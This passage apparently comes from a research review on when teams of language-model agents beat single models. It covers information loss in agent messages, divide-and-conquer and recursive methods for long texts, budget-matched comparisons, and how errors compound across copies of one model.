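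The models' success in the last row of the table doesn't show that they would change their minds later, because they received every fact in the first round, before any favourite had emerged. People in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment also did well with three partial lists at once, but did badly when they had already chosen a favourite.

### What a message has to contain

Sometimes a group fails even though every worker answers correctly, because the workers were asked for the wrong information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents checking an order. One is given the type of connector the customer wanted, and the other is given the type that arrived. If there are two possible types and both are equally likely, each agent should estimate a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it was given. To find out whether the order is correct, the agents need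 to share the connector types rather than their estimates.

Chu and Shen measure what a report of this kind loses. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $U$ all the evidence and $P$ the agents' probabilities. Leaving out anything that everyone knows, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = H(Y \mid P) - H(Y \mid U),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains. For the connectors, one bit of uncertainty remains after the estimates and none after the names, so the loss is the entire bit. If three sensors check the same machine and err independently, the loss is zero, because a simple formula can combine their probabilities exactly.

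In a fuller version of the order task, which also involved checking capacity and temperature, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A model that received the specifications answered all 60 correctly. Two of the three models tested had reported their probabilities without error, so for those two the shortfall came entirely from passing on probabilities instead of specifications. Ought's 2020 judges also passed on only a probability for each step. These probabilities are enough when the steps are separate checks, but they can hide a flaw in how two steps fit together.

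Another task gave one agent a table of repair decisions and the other the error code to look up in it. Each message could contain at most 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The pair solved 74 of 100 cases when the first agent had to send rows without knowing the code, and all 100 when the second agent sent the code first. A smaller model, Gemma, left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, so having the second agent write first worked no better than having the first agent send rows without the code.

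A compact code made it possible to send the whole table at once, even with 1,024 entries. The reader had everything it needed but still got three of 25 cases wrong. When Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as much reasoning, it got them all right. A reader can therefore have the whole source without being able to use it, and the gap between having and using it grows with length.

### When the whole is too long to read well

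Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, gave models texts of 128,000 tokens, about as long as a novel. In one condition the model read everything in a single pass. In the others, copies of it each read one chunk and another copy merged their answers. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024:

| Task | Whole text | 16,000-token chunks | 1,000-token chunks |
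|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value in a long list | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Scoring differs between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In the first four rows, the model did better when no single instance of it read the whole text.

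Xu and colleagues attribute the losses in a split system to information that no single chunk contains, mistakes in merging, and mistakes by the workers. To find how much of the score remains, multiply the shares kept at each stage. A system that keeps 90% after the split, 95% after merging and 95% after the workers' errors keeps 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. This is worse than a single reader who would keep 95%, but better than one who would keep 50%. In the experiments with people, someone who read the whole story or watched the whole film was close to the first kind of reader, while Llama at 128,000 tokens was often the second kind.

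The decline can be sudden. Llama looked up values perfectly at 32,000 tokens, scored 0.91 at 64,000 and fell to 0.15 at 128,000. Its loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the score, grew 20-fold in that last doubling. Splitting also causes more loss on longer texts, but Xu and colleagues argue that this loss grows only in proportion to the length. If so, splitting must work better beyond some length. That length varies with the model and the task. GPT-4o still looked up every value correctly at 128,000 tokens, so splitting could not have improved its score there.

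The character task shows the same loss as the human studies. The clue to who speaks a line may be another character's reply many pages away, and no worker sees both. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens did not help. Smaller chunks also worsened results on most tasks, because workers miss context outside their chunk, just as a human worker who sees only 400 characters of a letter misses the joke at its start.

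Merging works only if the workers return the information the merger needs. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number across two chunks, one containing 3 and 9 and the other 5 and 8. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the merger receives 9 and 8 but not the correct answer, 5. In Xu and colleagues' system, a planning model changed the instruction so that every worker returned its two smallest numbers.

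In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the text. They store the text as a variable outside the model, which at first receives little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text and to call other models on slices of it. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with giving GPT-5 the text directly. One task was to sort a long list of short questions by type and combine the results, and the other was to find all pairs of entries that met some condition.

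| Method | Sorting and combining (131,000 tokens) | Finding pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 writes code but can't call models on slices | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 writes code and calls models on slices | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The 12-point gain on the first task amounts to about six of its 50 questions, so it is modest evidence. On the second task, most of the gain came from the code, which can work through every pair without skipping any. The slices went to GPT-5 Mini, a weaker model, so better workers don't explain the improvement. Strict isolation doesn't explain it either, because the model in charge could open any part of the text.

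The recursive system consistently outperformed GPT-5 only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. The stories and reviews in the human experiments were shorter than that. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which can probably read longer texts before splitting them helps.

### Teams and single models with the same budget

A team may also outperform a single model only because it uses more reasoning tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, therefore gave one model and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions were short, but answering them required linking several facts. Members of most teams saw the full question.

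In the design closest to factored cognition, a planner wrote separate subtasks and workers solved them in parallel. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, this team averaged 36.9% correct, compared with 41.8% for the single model. With 10,000 tokens, the team averaged 39.9% and the single model 42.6%. Teams whose members debated or played different roles scored almost as high as the single model with 10,000 tokens. The single model did worse than most teams only with 100 tokens, which was too few for any of the systems to reason much.

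Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let $C$ be everything the single model can see and $M$ the messages that a team writes from it. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

which means that the messages can't contain more information about the answer $Y$ than their source does. A perfect reader with the whole source could always write the team's messages and use only those. The theorem promises nothing about an imperfect reader, and Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text. When they hid or replaced 30% of it, the single model was still ahead. At 70%, a team that worked through the question in steps did better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single model's lead but didn't remove it.

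Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found much larger differences on tasks where models use tools. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the same kind of team scored 0.282, compared with 0.568 for the single agent. The financial work had separate lines of research that agents could follow at the same time. To craft a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting agent had real work to do. The team used up its budget on messages.

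### What copies of one model change

The members of an ordinary HiddenBench group were all copies of one model with the same goal, yet they still did not share the facts each held. In the dispute over human teams, this supports those who doubt that a shared goal is enough. But the better discussion rules helped a lot, so the failure is hardly a fixed limit.

The low price of model labour makes a bigger difference. On Zhang and colleagues' two tasks, the recursive system cost 43 and 33 cents per question, against 14 and 16 cents for GPT-5 alone. That is two to three times as much, a similar ratio to Verroios and Bernstein's context tree, which cost about 2.6 times as much as having workers watch the whole film. But the recursive system added at most 29 cents per question, which few people would object to.

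Models still pass on errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3-Coder, the score on the sorting task was 48.0 with one layer of calls and 26.0 with a second layer, in which the workers could split their own pieces. Qwen3-Coder often made coding mistakes, and each extra layer gave it more chances to make them. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams without any checking and 4.4-fold under a coordinator, but those figures measure extra work visible in the agents' logs. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

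Copies can also agree for bad reasons. If ten copies read the same misleading sentence, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one copy's answer. *Consilience* (2026) lists amplifying shared errors among the risks of letting models deliberate. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a study of memory in groups of models, recommends against presenting the number of agents who stated a fact as evidence for it when their sources aren't independent.

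Zhang and colleagues also tested something like the manual that Saunders had proposed for human workers. They gave GPT-5.2 hard reasoning problems made of linked subproblems. It solved 26.0% of the mathematical ones when working alone. When it could call itself on parts of a problem but had to work out how to split the problem without help, it solved only 5.6%. With written hints on how to split the problems, it solved 32.0%.
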